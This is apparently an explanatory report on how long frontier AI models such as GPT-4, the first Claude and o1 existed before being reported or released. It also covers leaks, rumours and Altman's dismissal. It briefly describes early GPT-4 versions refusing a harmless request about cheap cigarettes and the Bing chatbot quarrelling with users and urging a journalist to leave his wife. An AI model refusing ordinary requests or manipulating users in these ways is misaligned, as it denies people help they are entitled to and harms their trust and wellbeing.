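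Bill Gates also saw the model early, through his long association with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. A week after the release, he wrote that in mid-2022 he had challenged OpenAI to build a system that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, an American test for secondary school students, and had expected it to take two or three years. In September the team showed him a model that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. This matches OpenAI's own figure for the pretrained GPT-4, which scored 98.3 per cent, or 59 out of 60, on an AP Biology paper. Gates's account is good evidence that OpenAI could demonstrate this ability to someone outside the company within weeks of the end of pretraining.

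Microsoft's researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it and published their experiments on 22 March 2023. Some business customers also had access before release. Winaero's *The Bing chatbot is actually based on the GPT-4 language model* lists Duolingo, Stripe and Khan Academy among the companies building on it, and Casetext must have had access to test it on the bar exam. Be My Eyes, the maker of an app for visually impaired people, was the only partner with access to GPT-4's image abilities at launch.

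On the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that its employees had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help judge the output of AI systems. This was full internal deployment, though OpenAI did not say when it began.

### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for how long it spent on safety work for GPT-4. Its release-day announcement described six months of "iteratively aligning" the model. The first version of the system card, published the same day, reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

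GPT-4's pretraining ended in August 2022, and OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. The gap was between 195 and 225 days, or about six and a half to seven and a half months. Six months is a reasonable round figure for Lowe's fine-tuning. Eight months before the release was mid-July, a few weeks before pretraining ended.

OpenAI later changed the card's figure from eight months to six. According to a footnote in the revised card, some safety work began even earlier, such as tests of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The revision dates from late 2023 or after, because it mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI announced that September. The eight months may cover all the safety work, including tests on the unfinished model, while the six cover work on the pretrained one. Another possibility is that someone counted August and March as whole months.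 Under either explanation, the difference is not evidence that a finished GPT-4 sat unused for an extra two months.

### Withheld or unfinished?

People often describe these months as a voluntary delay, in which OpenAI held back a finished product to make it safe. The system card partly supports this view. It lists the danger of racing, in which competing companies cut corners on safety, as one reason for spending six months on the work before launch. OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that either delaying another six months or announcing the launch more quietly would slow it. OpenAI did not delay further, and the card does not explain why, though it does note that quiet announcements had recently been of limited use.

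The other reading is that GPT-4 was not yet a product. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI said in its announcement that the pretrained GPT-4 needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Expert red-teamers found it so hard to work with that OpenAI based its published safety analysis on fine-tuned versions.

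OpenAI next had hired trainers write examples of good answers, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. Trainers also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. It then adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the one Google had not applied to LaMDA from end to end. It makes a model more helpful and less harmful at the same time, which is why the two readings are hard to separate.

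For sensitive subjects, OpenAI added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a written set of rules to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded both refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to innocent ones, because early versions of GPT-4 sometimes answered the former and refused the latter. In OpenAI's examples, one early version gave a general answer to a question about making a bomb, and another refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

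OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to reduce invented facts. The model answered a prompt, listed the false or unsupported statements in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. The original and corrected answers became training examples. After these and other changes, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose from 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent. The released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content.

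Some of this work could not have happened in August, when pretraining ended, because it relied on feedback from ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT was not public until 30 November. OpenAI says that it used this feedback to improve the GPT-4 it released in March. According to the system card, the training data included conversations that users had marked as factually wrong.

A company less worried about harm, or more worried about competitors, could have launched an early GPT-4 before the end of 2022 and fixed its faults after release. GPT-4-early could follow instructions, and experts worked with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year despite its many faults.

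Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Microsoft researchers' tests, said in a talk soon after the release that he had asked successive versions of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in computer code. The drawings improved for a while as OpenAI trained the model, then got worse once OpenAI began training it for safety. This suggests that early testers had a version that was better at some things than the one the public received, though one drawing task is weak evidence about general ability, and OpenAI's exam averages hardly changed.

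### What Bing's chatbot adds

Microsoft's new Bing was the closest thing to a trial of releasing GPT-4 early. Microsoft began a preview on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4, and later said that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version of the model.

Some conversations with the chatbot went badly. In one that was widely shared, it insisted that the year was still 2022, told the user that he had not been a good user, and claimed "I have been a good Bing". In a long conversation with a New York Times journalist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*, published on the day of GPT-4's release, still mentioned the chatbot's disputes with users.

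Bing's behaviour suggests that GPT-4 was unfinished in the autumn of 2022, since Microsoft would presumably have used a polished version if one had been ready. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft had customised the model for search and combined it with its own system, Prometheus, so some of the faults may have been Microsoft's. The company also brought the worst behaviour under control largely by shortening conversations, which it could have done just as easily then.

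The evidence suggests that GPT-4 was more likely unfinished than withheld for most of this period. It had its knowledge by August 2022, was good enough to demonstrate by September, and was available to experts in an early version that autumn. A version fit for the general public probably did not exist until early 2023. Safety was one reason the work took so long, but the same training made GPT-4 both safe and usable, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI was holding back a model that was ready to launch.

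### Rumours, hints and the announcement

Kahn writes that people who follow AI had known of a project called GPT-4 for at least a year before its release. They did not know what it could do, and speculation spread. A popular chart showed GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3. Altman rejected the chart in a January 2023 interview, where he also called the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and warned that people were "begging to be disappointed".

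He was right to lower expectations, because many people hoped for a machine with human-level general intelligence. But he was speaking five months after pretraining ended, and he gave the public no sign that the model was already beating ChatGPT by a wide margin in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has never officially answered the rumours about the model's size. Even at release, it withheld the number of parameters, the computing power and the training data, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn that competition was the main reason.

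Reports about Bing were more accurate. Semafor reported on 1 February 2023 that Microsoft would build GPT-4 into its search engine. When Microsoft launched the new Bing six days later, it didn't mention GPT-4 by name or deny the story, according to Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ‘next-generation’ AI model is behind Microsoft’s new search* reports that Microsoft described the model as a "next-generation" OpenAI system, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft kept to that description for five weeks, according to Neowin's *Yes, Microsoft’s Bing Chat is already using OpenAI’s GPT-4*.

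On 9 March 2023 Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, told an audience that GPT-4 would come out the following week and would handle several kinds of media, including video. It did come out that week, but it accepted only text and images, not video.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. That afternoon Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed that users of the preview had already been using an early version of the model for up to five weeks. GeekWire described the preview's use of GPT-4 as "largely assumed but never confirmed". A forum copy of Mehdi's statement, *Confirmed*, gives six weeks, but five is correct for the public preview, which had been running for 35 days.

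By then, millions of people had used the preview without knowing which model it ran on, which is an unusual kind of secrecy. Users could see that Bing's chatbot was capable and erratic, and many guessed the reason. But researchers could not be confident that Bing's behavior was evidence of how GPT-4 behaved, and people alarmed by the chatbot in February could not tell whether Microsoft had misused an old model or was showing them OpenAI's next one.

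### The first Claude

Anthropic more clearly claimed to have withheld Claude deliberately. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because demonstrating advanced abilities could speed up AI development across the industry. It said that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems was smaller.

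If that is accurate, Anthropic had a capable chatbot at least six months before ChatGPT appeared and gave up the chance to be first. The stated reason is more believable because Anthropic lost an advantage by waiting. The timing also fits, since there was less to gain from waiting once ChatGPT had started the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start.

However, Anthropic is the only source for the spring date and for its own motives, and it published both when it was about to start selling the product. It was also a young company with little experience of running a service for the public, so it may not have been ready to launch in 2022 even if it had wanted to. The first version was also not the one that customers received. Anthropic continued to develop its training methods, and in December 2022 it published a technique called constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and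 correct its own answers using a list of written principles. It later said that it had used this for Claude. The objection that a 2022 model was unfinished therefore applies to Claude as well as to GPT-4, and Anthropic did not publish dated test scores that would help to settle it.

News of Claude came out gradually. In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, so specialists knew it was building chatbots, just as readers of the Meena paper knew about Google. In early January 2023 early testers began posting comparisons of Claude with ChatGPT, and the technology press reported them. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo tested the model privately for several months. On 14 March Anthropic opened Claude to businesses and developers who applied, and the public could use it through partners' apps such as Quora's Poe.

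### The dates for both models

The best report date for GPT-4 is 7 February 2023, when Microsoft described the model as more powerful than ChatGPT and began letting people try it. Semafor had named the model on 1 February, and using that date instead would shorten the undisclosed period by six days. The confirmation date is 14 March, when an official source first linked the unnamed model in Bing to GPT-4.

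Public access is harder to date. On 14 March anyone willing to pay for ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4. Bing's free preview had opened to applications five weeks earlier, but it had a waiting list. That list had almost disappeared by 16 March, Morris (2023) reports in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*. Counting the preview as public access would reduce the release delay to 160 to 190 days and leave no time between the first report and public access. The table uses 14 March because people on Bing's waiting list could not yet use the preview.

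Claude's dates are rougher, and spring here means March to May. Anthropic didn't open its own chat website to the public until July 2023, and counting that as the release would add about four months to Claude's release delay.

| Date or interval | GPT-4 | First Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Existence date | August 2022 | Spring 2022 |
| Report date | 7 February 2023 | Early January 2023 |
| Confirmation date | 14 March 2023 | By 8 March 2023 |
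| Public access date | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Undisclosed period | 160 to 190 days | About 7 to 10 months |
| Release delay | 195 to 225 days | About 9 to 12 months |

The dates for GPT-4 apply only to text. Training of the version that understands images also ended in 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*. OpenAI demonstrated that version on 14 March 2023 but did not begin offering it to ChatGPT customers until late September, nearly nine months or more after training ended.

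## From Q* to Strawberry to o1, 2023 to 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers. Journalists had been reporting on the research behind it for almost ten months, first under the name Q* (pronounced "Q star") and then as Strawberry. Their sources were mostly unnamed, and the reports ranged from accurate details of the coming product to a warning about a discovery that might threaten humanity. Most of the claims can be checked now that o1 is public.

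### What o1 turned out to be

Earlier chatbots usually began their answer at once, but o1 first writes a long chain of thought in which it tries an approach, corrects mistakes and starts again if necessary. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check whether the result is correct. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training only in outline and does not explain how the company assigned rewards. OpenAI showed customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, partly for competitive reasons.

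In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explained why writing out the steps helps a model. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but they need time and something to write on. A language model has a similar problem because it does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out the steps gives it more computation for the problem and lets it build on its intermediate results. McGrew added that published text usually leaves out the thinking behind the finished product, so the model could not learn to reason this way by imitation and "had to figure it out for itself".

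OpenAI found that o1's scores rose steadily with more training and with more thinking time per question. OpenAI's charts plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before.

A model can also use extra computing to attempt the same question several times. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 26 times and each wrong one no more than about six, so the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Choosing the most common answer does not help if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

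Another option is to generate many answers and have a scoring program pick the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^n

With *p* at only 1 per cent and 1,000 attempts, this is more than 99.99 per cent. The difficulty is then recognising the right answer. OpenAI encountered this problem when it entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same rules as the human contestants. The system scored 213 points by carefully choosing the 50 submissions it was allowed per problem, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so it could often write a better program than those it had chosen under the 50-submission limit.

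OpenAI's main mathematics test was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o was the company's leading public model at the time.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a scoring program | Not given | Not given | 93% |

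OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o's average as 12 per cent, which matches neither figure in its table, but o1's lead is large whichever figure is used. Voting across 64 attempts added only about four points to GPT-4o's score. A single attempt by o1 still scored far higher, so most of the improvement came from training the model to reason.

OpenAI led its announcement with results from o1, which it was still preparing, but gave customers the weaker o1-preview. The full o1 followed in December, and OpenAI later published results from other reasoning models well before releasing them.

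The gains were also uneven. Human trainers who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on them.

### Q* in November 2023

Altman gave the first hint on 16 November 2023, when he said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. He did not say what the company had discovered, and few people noticed the remark. OpenAI's board dismissed him the next day. He returned on 21 November, after more than 700 employees threatened to leave.

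The day after his return, Reuters and The Information, a technology news site, reported a breakthrough at OpenAI. The Information, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the work, said senior researchers had built a model called Q* that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. According to a summary in The Decoder, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor had built the model on earlier work by Sutskever, and a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for several weeks.

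Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) went much further, citing two unnamed people who said several researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not respond to its questions. One of the two people said that Q* did mathematics only at the level of grade-school students, but that researchers were very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify Q*'s abilities. Several sources confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, but only one of them said that the company had formed it from two earlier teams and that it was working on the reasoning of existing models.

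Grade-school mathematics was an odd cause for alarm, because OpenAI had already reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of a standard set of such problems, although it had trained the model on some similar ones. If the leak was accurate, researchers must have been excited by how Q* reached its answers or how fast it was improving, but Reuters did not explain either. The Information soon described its own article as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. It also quoted Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, who mocked the excitement on Twitter in a reply to a screenshot of Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing claiming that Australia does not exist.

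OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, but one of the agency's sources said Mira Murati, a senior executive, had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff. In The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), an OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy.

The following week The Verge asked Altman what Q* was. He had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* The Decoder reasonably read this as an indirect confirmation, since Altman could easily have called the story false. But he confirmed only that something real had leaked, not what Q* could do. Altman held a company-wide meeting about Q* about two weeks after his return, according to SuperSummary's study guide to journalist Karen Hao's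 book *Empire of AI*. OpenAI called the algorithm a "breakthrough" but refused to release data that would let others test it.

### Strawberry in the summer of 2024

The next substantial reports came in July 2024, when Bloomberg described an OpenAI staff meeting and reproduced an internal document that set out five levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, "reasoners" with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first level but "on the cusp" of the second. They also demonstrated a research project that they said had new human-like reasoning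 skills. OpenAI confirmed the meeting but would not discuss what it had shown.

Reuters revealed the name Strawberry in the same month. *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* relied on an internal document that Reuters had seen in May and on a person familiar with the project, which was much stronger sourcing than it had for Q*. Reuters reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and involved a special form of post-training. According to the document, OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out "deep research". It also planned to test them on the work of software and machine learning engineers. The document did not explain how Strawberry worked, which the source described as a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI.

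Two other sources told Reuters that earlier in 2024 they had seen demonstrations of what OpenAI staff said was Q*, in which it answered difficult science and mathematics questions that no model on the market could. Four others said they had heard OpenAI privately tell developers and outside parties that it was about to release technology with much better reasoning. OpenAI did not directly address Reuters' questions about Strawberry. Its spokesperson said only that research into new abilities was common practice and that the industry expected reasoning to improve.

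Axios was sceptical, noting that eight months had passed since the breakthrough rumours, that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, and that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon". That was a fair judgement of what the public could see, but OpenAI released o1-preview two months later.

In August The Information, citing two people who had been involved, reported that OpenAI hoped to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot as early as autumn. The chatbot would use a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. OpenAI had shown the technology to American national security officials that summer, according to a person with direct knowledge of the meetings. The company was also reportedly using the larger version to produce training data for its next flagship model, code-named Orion.

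On 10 September, The Information published its last report before the release, citing two people who had tried the model. They expected a launch within two weeks and said the first version would handle text but not images, according to Singh's *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) adds that they said the model would think for 10 to 20 seconds before answering and that OpenAI would limit how many messages users could send each hour. Some testers complained that it took too long over simple questions and that the answers were not always worth the wait. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

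OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT customers two days later. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that the company had called the model Strawberry internally.

### How the leaks compare with the released model

| Claim | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a model that solves unfamiliar mathematical problems | November 2023 | Right about the research; OpenAI has never published results for Q* itself |
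| The discovery could threaten humanity | November 2023 | Never settled; nothing in o1's first results supports it |
| Strawberry is the new name for Q* | July 2024 | Probably right, though it rests on unnamed sources |
| The method improves a model after pretraining | July 2024 | Right |
| The models will browse the web and do research | July 2024 | Right as a plan, but o1-preview could not browse |
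| OpenAI will launch Strawberry as soon as the autumn | August 2024 | Right |
| Strawberry produces training data for Orion | August 2024 | Never settled |
| OpenAI will launch it within two weeks | September 2024 | Right; it took two days |
| It handles only text and pauses before answering | September 2024 | Right |
| OpenAI will set hourly message limits | September 2024 | Partly right; the limits were weekly |
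| It is good at business tasks such as marketing plans | September 2024 | Doubtful, given OpenAI's own preference tests |

The September report was the most accurate, but it was also the easiest to get right, because its sources had used a nearly finished product. Reuters' July story is more impressive because it correctly described the kind of training involved while OpenAI was saying nothing, and it was right about the company's longer-term plans. OpenAI launched a web research tool called Deep Research in February 2025, seven months after the phrase appeared in the leak. McGrew later said the o1 team already knew it wanted the model to use tools but found this difficult to implement.

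The sources were least reliable when they interpreted what they had seen. An employee who watches a demonstration can accurately report that a model solved a problem, but may be no better able than an informed outsider to predict whether the result is a step towards AGI or a danger to humanity. Reuters attributed these judgements to its sources, but many readers remembered the threat to humanity and forgot the grade-school mathematics.

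### The letter and Altman's dismissal

Reuters reported that the letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances that led the board to dismiss Altman. In an early version of the story, quoted by The Verge, Reuters reported that Murati had told staff the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In a copy dated 24 November, Murati acknowledges only that Q* and a letter existed, which does not show that the letter affected the board's decision.

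A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. OpenAI told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board to act. Two people who knew the project confirmed to the magazine that Q* was real but doubted that it was alarming. At that point the evidence was mostly conflicting accounts from unnamed people, plus a denial from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in issuing one.

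Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, complained about his lack of candour on a podcast in May 2024. She said, for example, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

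Sutskever, testifying at the same trial, confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he also said he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year before the dismissal. If so, his doubts began around the end of 2022, long before the demonstration of Q* that circulated in the autumn of 2023.

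A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on dozens of interviews, gives a similar account. Al-Sibai (2025), in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, summarises the book's explanation as power struggles. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, although he said he did not benefit from it. Murati had also told directors that she doubted his leadership. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board finished an investigation in March 2024. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes.

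This does not quite prove Reuters wrong, since a letter could have been one of several causes. But the directors had good reason to mention such a letter if it had mattered to them. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told them the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. A staff warning about a danger to humanity would have been a strong answer, and the directors had little need to keep Q* secret from the company's own executives. None of these accounts describes a director giving that answer. The letter, if it existed, probably had little or nothing to do with the dismissal.

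The claim was still made more strongly as it was repeated. The day after Reuters' report, Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune that the breakthrough "may have contributed" to Altman's removal. By December, *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* (2023) noted that later reporting had not connected the breakthrough to his removal. In September 2024, although the evidence had if anything become weaker, SiliconANGLE reported that Strawberry had been revealed as one of the main reasons for the dismissal.

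### Clues in published research

OpenAI had published part of the idea behind o1 before the name Q* leaked. In May 2023 it released a paper on solving mathematical problems in which, as Metz describes it, the company rewarded a model for each correct step instead of only for a correct final answer. Each step matters because errors accumulate. If a model gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, the whole solution is right only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent. Rewarding steps also discourages a model from reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning, but a person or another model has to judge every step.

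A source in Reuters' July 2024 story compared Strawberry to another published method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Stanford researchers developed in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the researchers train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. They then repeat the process with the improved model, which can solve harder problems and so produce better training material. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that the prospect of pushing this further was "both exciting and terrifying", but he had no knowledge of Strawberry.

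Many outsiders based their guesses on the name Q*. In reinforcement learning, *Q* stands for the expected value of an action, and Q* for that value when every later choice is the best possible. A* is an algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. Some people therefore guessed that OpenAI had combined a language model with a search through branching lines of reasoning, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo searched through possible moves in Go.

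The guesses about reinforcement learning and about using more computing power on each answer were right. The guess about a separate search program looks wrong, at least for o1. OpenAI describes a model that writes its own chain of thought and learns when to abandon an approach, so any searching happens within the text. It has not disclosed whether it trained o1 with the step-by-step rewards from its 2023 paper. One connection is Hunter Lightman, who co-wrote that paper and appears in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

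Outsiders could thus find most of the ingredients in print, but they could not tell which combination worked, or how well it would work with far more computing power. OpenAI had been working on those questions for years. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the company was beginning to experiment with extra computing at answer time in 2020 and started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021. He also recalled reading academic papers and realising that the researchers had rediscovered something OpenAI had found long before.

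### A false alarm in January 2025

Anonymous social media accounts also claimed to have inside knowledge of OpenAI, but they were much less reliable than the news reports. In mid-September 2023, an account called Jimmy Apples posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". Altman repeated the phrase on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was joking and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment. The Decoder later suggested that Jimmy Apples might have been referring to Q*. That is possible, but the post was too vague to check, so almost any later advance would have seemed to confirm it.

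A more elaborate rumour spread in January 2025. According to a reconstruction by Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum, it began when accounts that appeared to have links with OpenAI posted excitedly about unspecified internal progress. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI, offered the possible explanation that OpenAI's staff might feel close to superintelligence because of what their reasoning models could do. Several anonymous accounts then implied that OpenAI had just trained a model whose abilities had frightened its researchers, and linked the model to the "innovators" level of the scale that Bloomberg had reported.

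Gwern's comment went viral, and people who passed it on turned a suggestion about how staff might feel into a claim about what OpenAI had achieved. Then a genuine news story appeared about GPT-4b micro, an OpenAI model for biological research. The anonymous accounts began to say that the secret model they were describing had also produced an innovation in health and longevity, but was much more general than GPT-4b micro. Axios published a story about "PhD-level superagents" and a planned briefing by Altman for Donald Trump, which seemed to support the accounts' claims. The accounts went further, claiming that superintelligence was "weeks, not years" away and that OpenAI would keep the new model from the public until 2026.

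Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on o1, complained about "vague AI hype" and said that the company had not achieved superintelligence. Altman then called the hype on Twitter "out of control again". The accounts went quiet, and superintelligence did not arrive within the promised weeks.

Readers had several reasons for doubt before Altman spoke. The supposed insiders never proved that they worked at OpenAI or knew anyone who did. One claimed to be blackmailing the company's leaders into letting him post secrets. Another seemed to be relying on the first, so their matching accounts may have come from one source. No employee posting under a real name supported the story, and the only one known to have publicly commented denied it. The most revealing sign was that details about health research appeared only after journalists had reported on a health-related model.

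The Axios article is a harder case, because Axios is an established news organisation and did report that some OpenAI staff were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Ruthenis points out that Axios did not attribute the claim about superagents to anyone at OpenAI. He leans towards thinking that OpenAI orchestrated the whole episode, but he has little evidence beyond the timing and acknowledges it could have been a coincidence or a leak from a newspaper. A simpler explanation is that anonymous people were looking for attention.

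The Q* and Strawberry stories also relied on unnamed sources, so anonymity alone is not a good reason to reject a claim. But the journalists knew who their sources were and said what they could not verify. Reuters' Strawberry report also drew on a document, while readers of the January rumour had only the accounts' claims.

### The dates for Q* and o1

The best date to use for the first report is 22 November 2023, when The Information and Reuters named Q* and described its ability to solve mathematical problems. OpenAI released o1-preview 295 days later. The release date counts as the confirmation date because Altman's much earlier remark about a leak did not describe any ability.

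The date the capability first existed is less certain. Employees had reportedly been watching a demonstration of Q* for several weeks before the first reports, which fits Altman's hint about a discovery in late October or early November. The underlying advance apparently came earlier in 2023. McGrew recalls experiments and ideas going back to 2020, but he doesn't describe a model from then that could do what o1 did.

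Q* may also have been much weaker than o1. If it was at grade-school level in 2023, OpenAI had no model yet that could solve most AIME problems. The demonstrations that Reuters' sources saw in 2024 are better evidence of an ability close to o1's, and they imply a considerably shorter delay. The table therefore lists the two abilities separately.

| Date or interval | Q*: unfamiliar but simple mathematics | Strawberry: difficult science and mathematics |
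|---|---|---|
| Existence date | By early November 2023 | Between January and July 2024 |
| Report date | 22 November 2023 | July 2024 |
| Confirmation date | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Public access date | 12 September 2024, through o1-preview | 12 September 2024, through o1-preview |
| Undisclosed period | At least several weeks | Up to about 6 months |
| Release delay | At least 10 months | About 2 to 8 months |

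## Results announced before the models, 2024 to 2025

In the year after o1's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published striking scores for models they were holding back. The public learned of these abilities from the developers rather than from leaks, but the developers also supplied most of the evidence. In the spring of 2024, by contrast, people could try an unreleased model, but nobody would tell them whose it was.

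### An anonymous chatbot in the Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website, then run by the research group LMSYS, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. If ties are ignored, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

LMSYS (2024) published a policy on 1 March that let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. Under the policy, LMSYS would keep each model on the site until it had enough votes for a stable rating. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time against it.

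In late April a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there. OpenAI's original GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, was far too weak to give the answers people were getting. Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that word spread on Sunday 28 April and that a limit of eight queries a day made the model hard to test. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, found it comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best public model, and sometimes better. Others praised its code. One researcher was impressed that it solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem at the first attempt, though solutions to past Olympiad problems are easy to find online and may have been in its training data.

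Two clues also pointed to OpenAI. The model's hidden instructions, which Willison published, named OpenAI and GPT-4, and the model seemed to use OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, according to The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* Neither was conclusive, because models' descriptions of themselves are often wrong and a smaller developer could have trained its own model on OpenAI's output. Altman encouraged the speculation by posting that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". He then told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, as Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024) reported. LMSYS took it offline on 30 April, citing heavy traffic, and confirmed only that it was a preview of a developer's unreleased model.

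About a week later two variants appeared, called "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". By 7 May a user who exceeded the query limit had received an error message containing details of OpenAI's platform, which established that the chatbots came from OpenAI (Willison, 2024, *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*). OpenAI confirmed this on 13 May, when it launched GPT-4o and its researcher William Fedus wrote that the company had been testing a version in the Arena as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The original gpt2-chatbot was presumably an earlier version of the same model.

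For about two weeks, the public could use a version of GPT-4o without knowing its name. Users correctly judged that it was somewhat better than GPT-4 Turbo and probably came from OpenAI. They could not have learned from typed questions that GPT-4o would also hold spoken conversations, the main novelty of its launch.

### The o3 announcement

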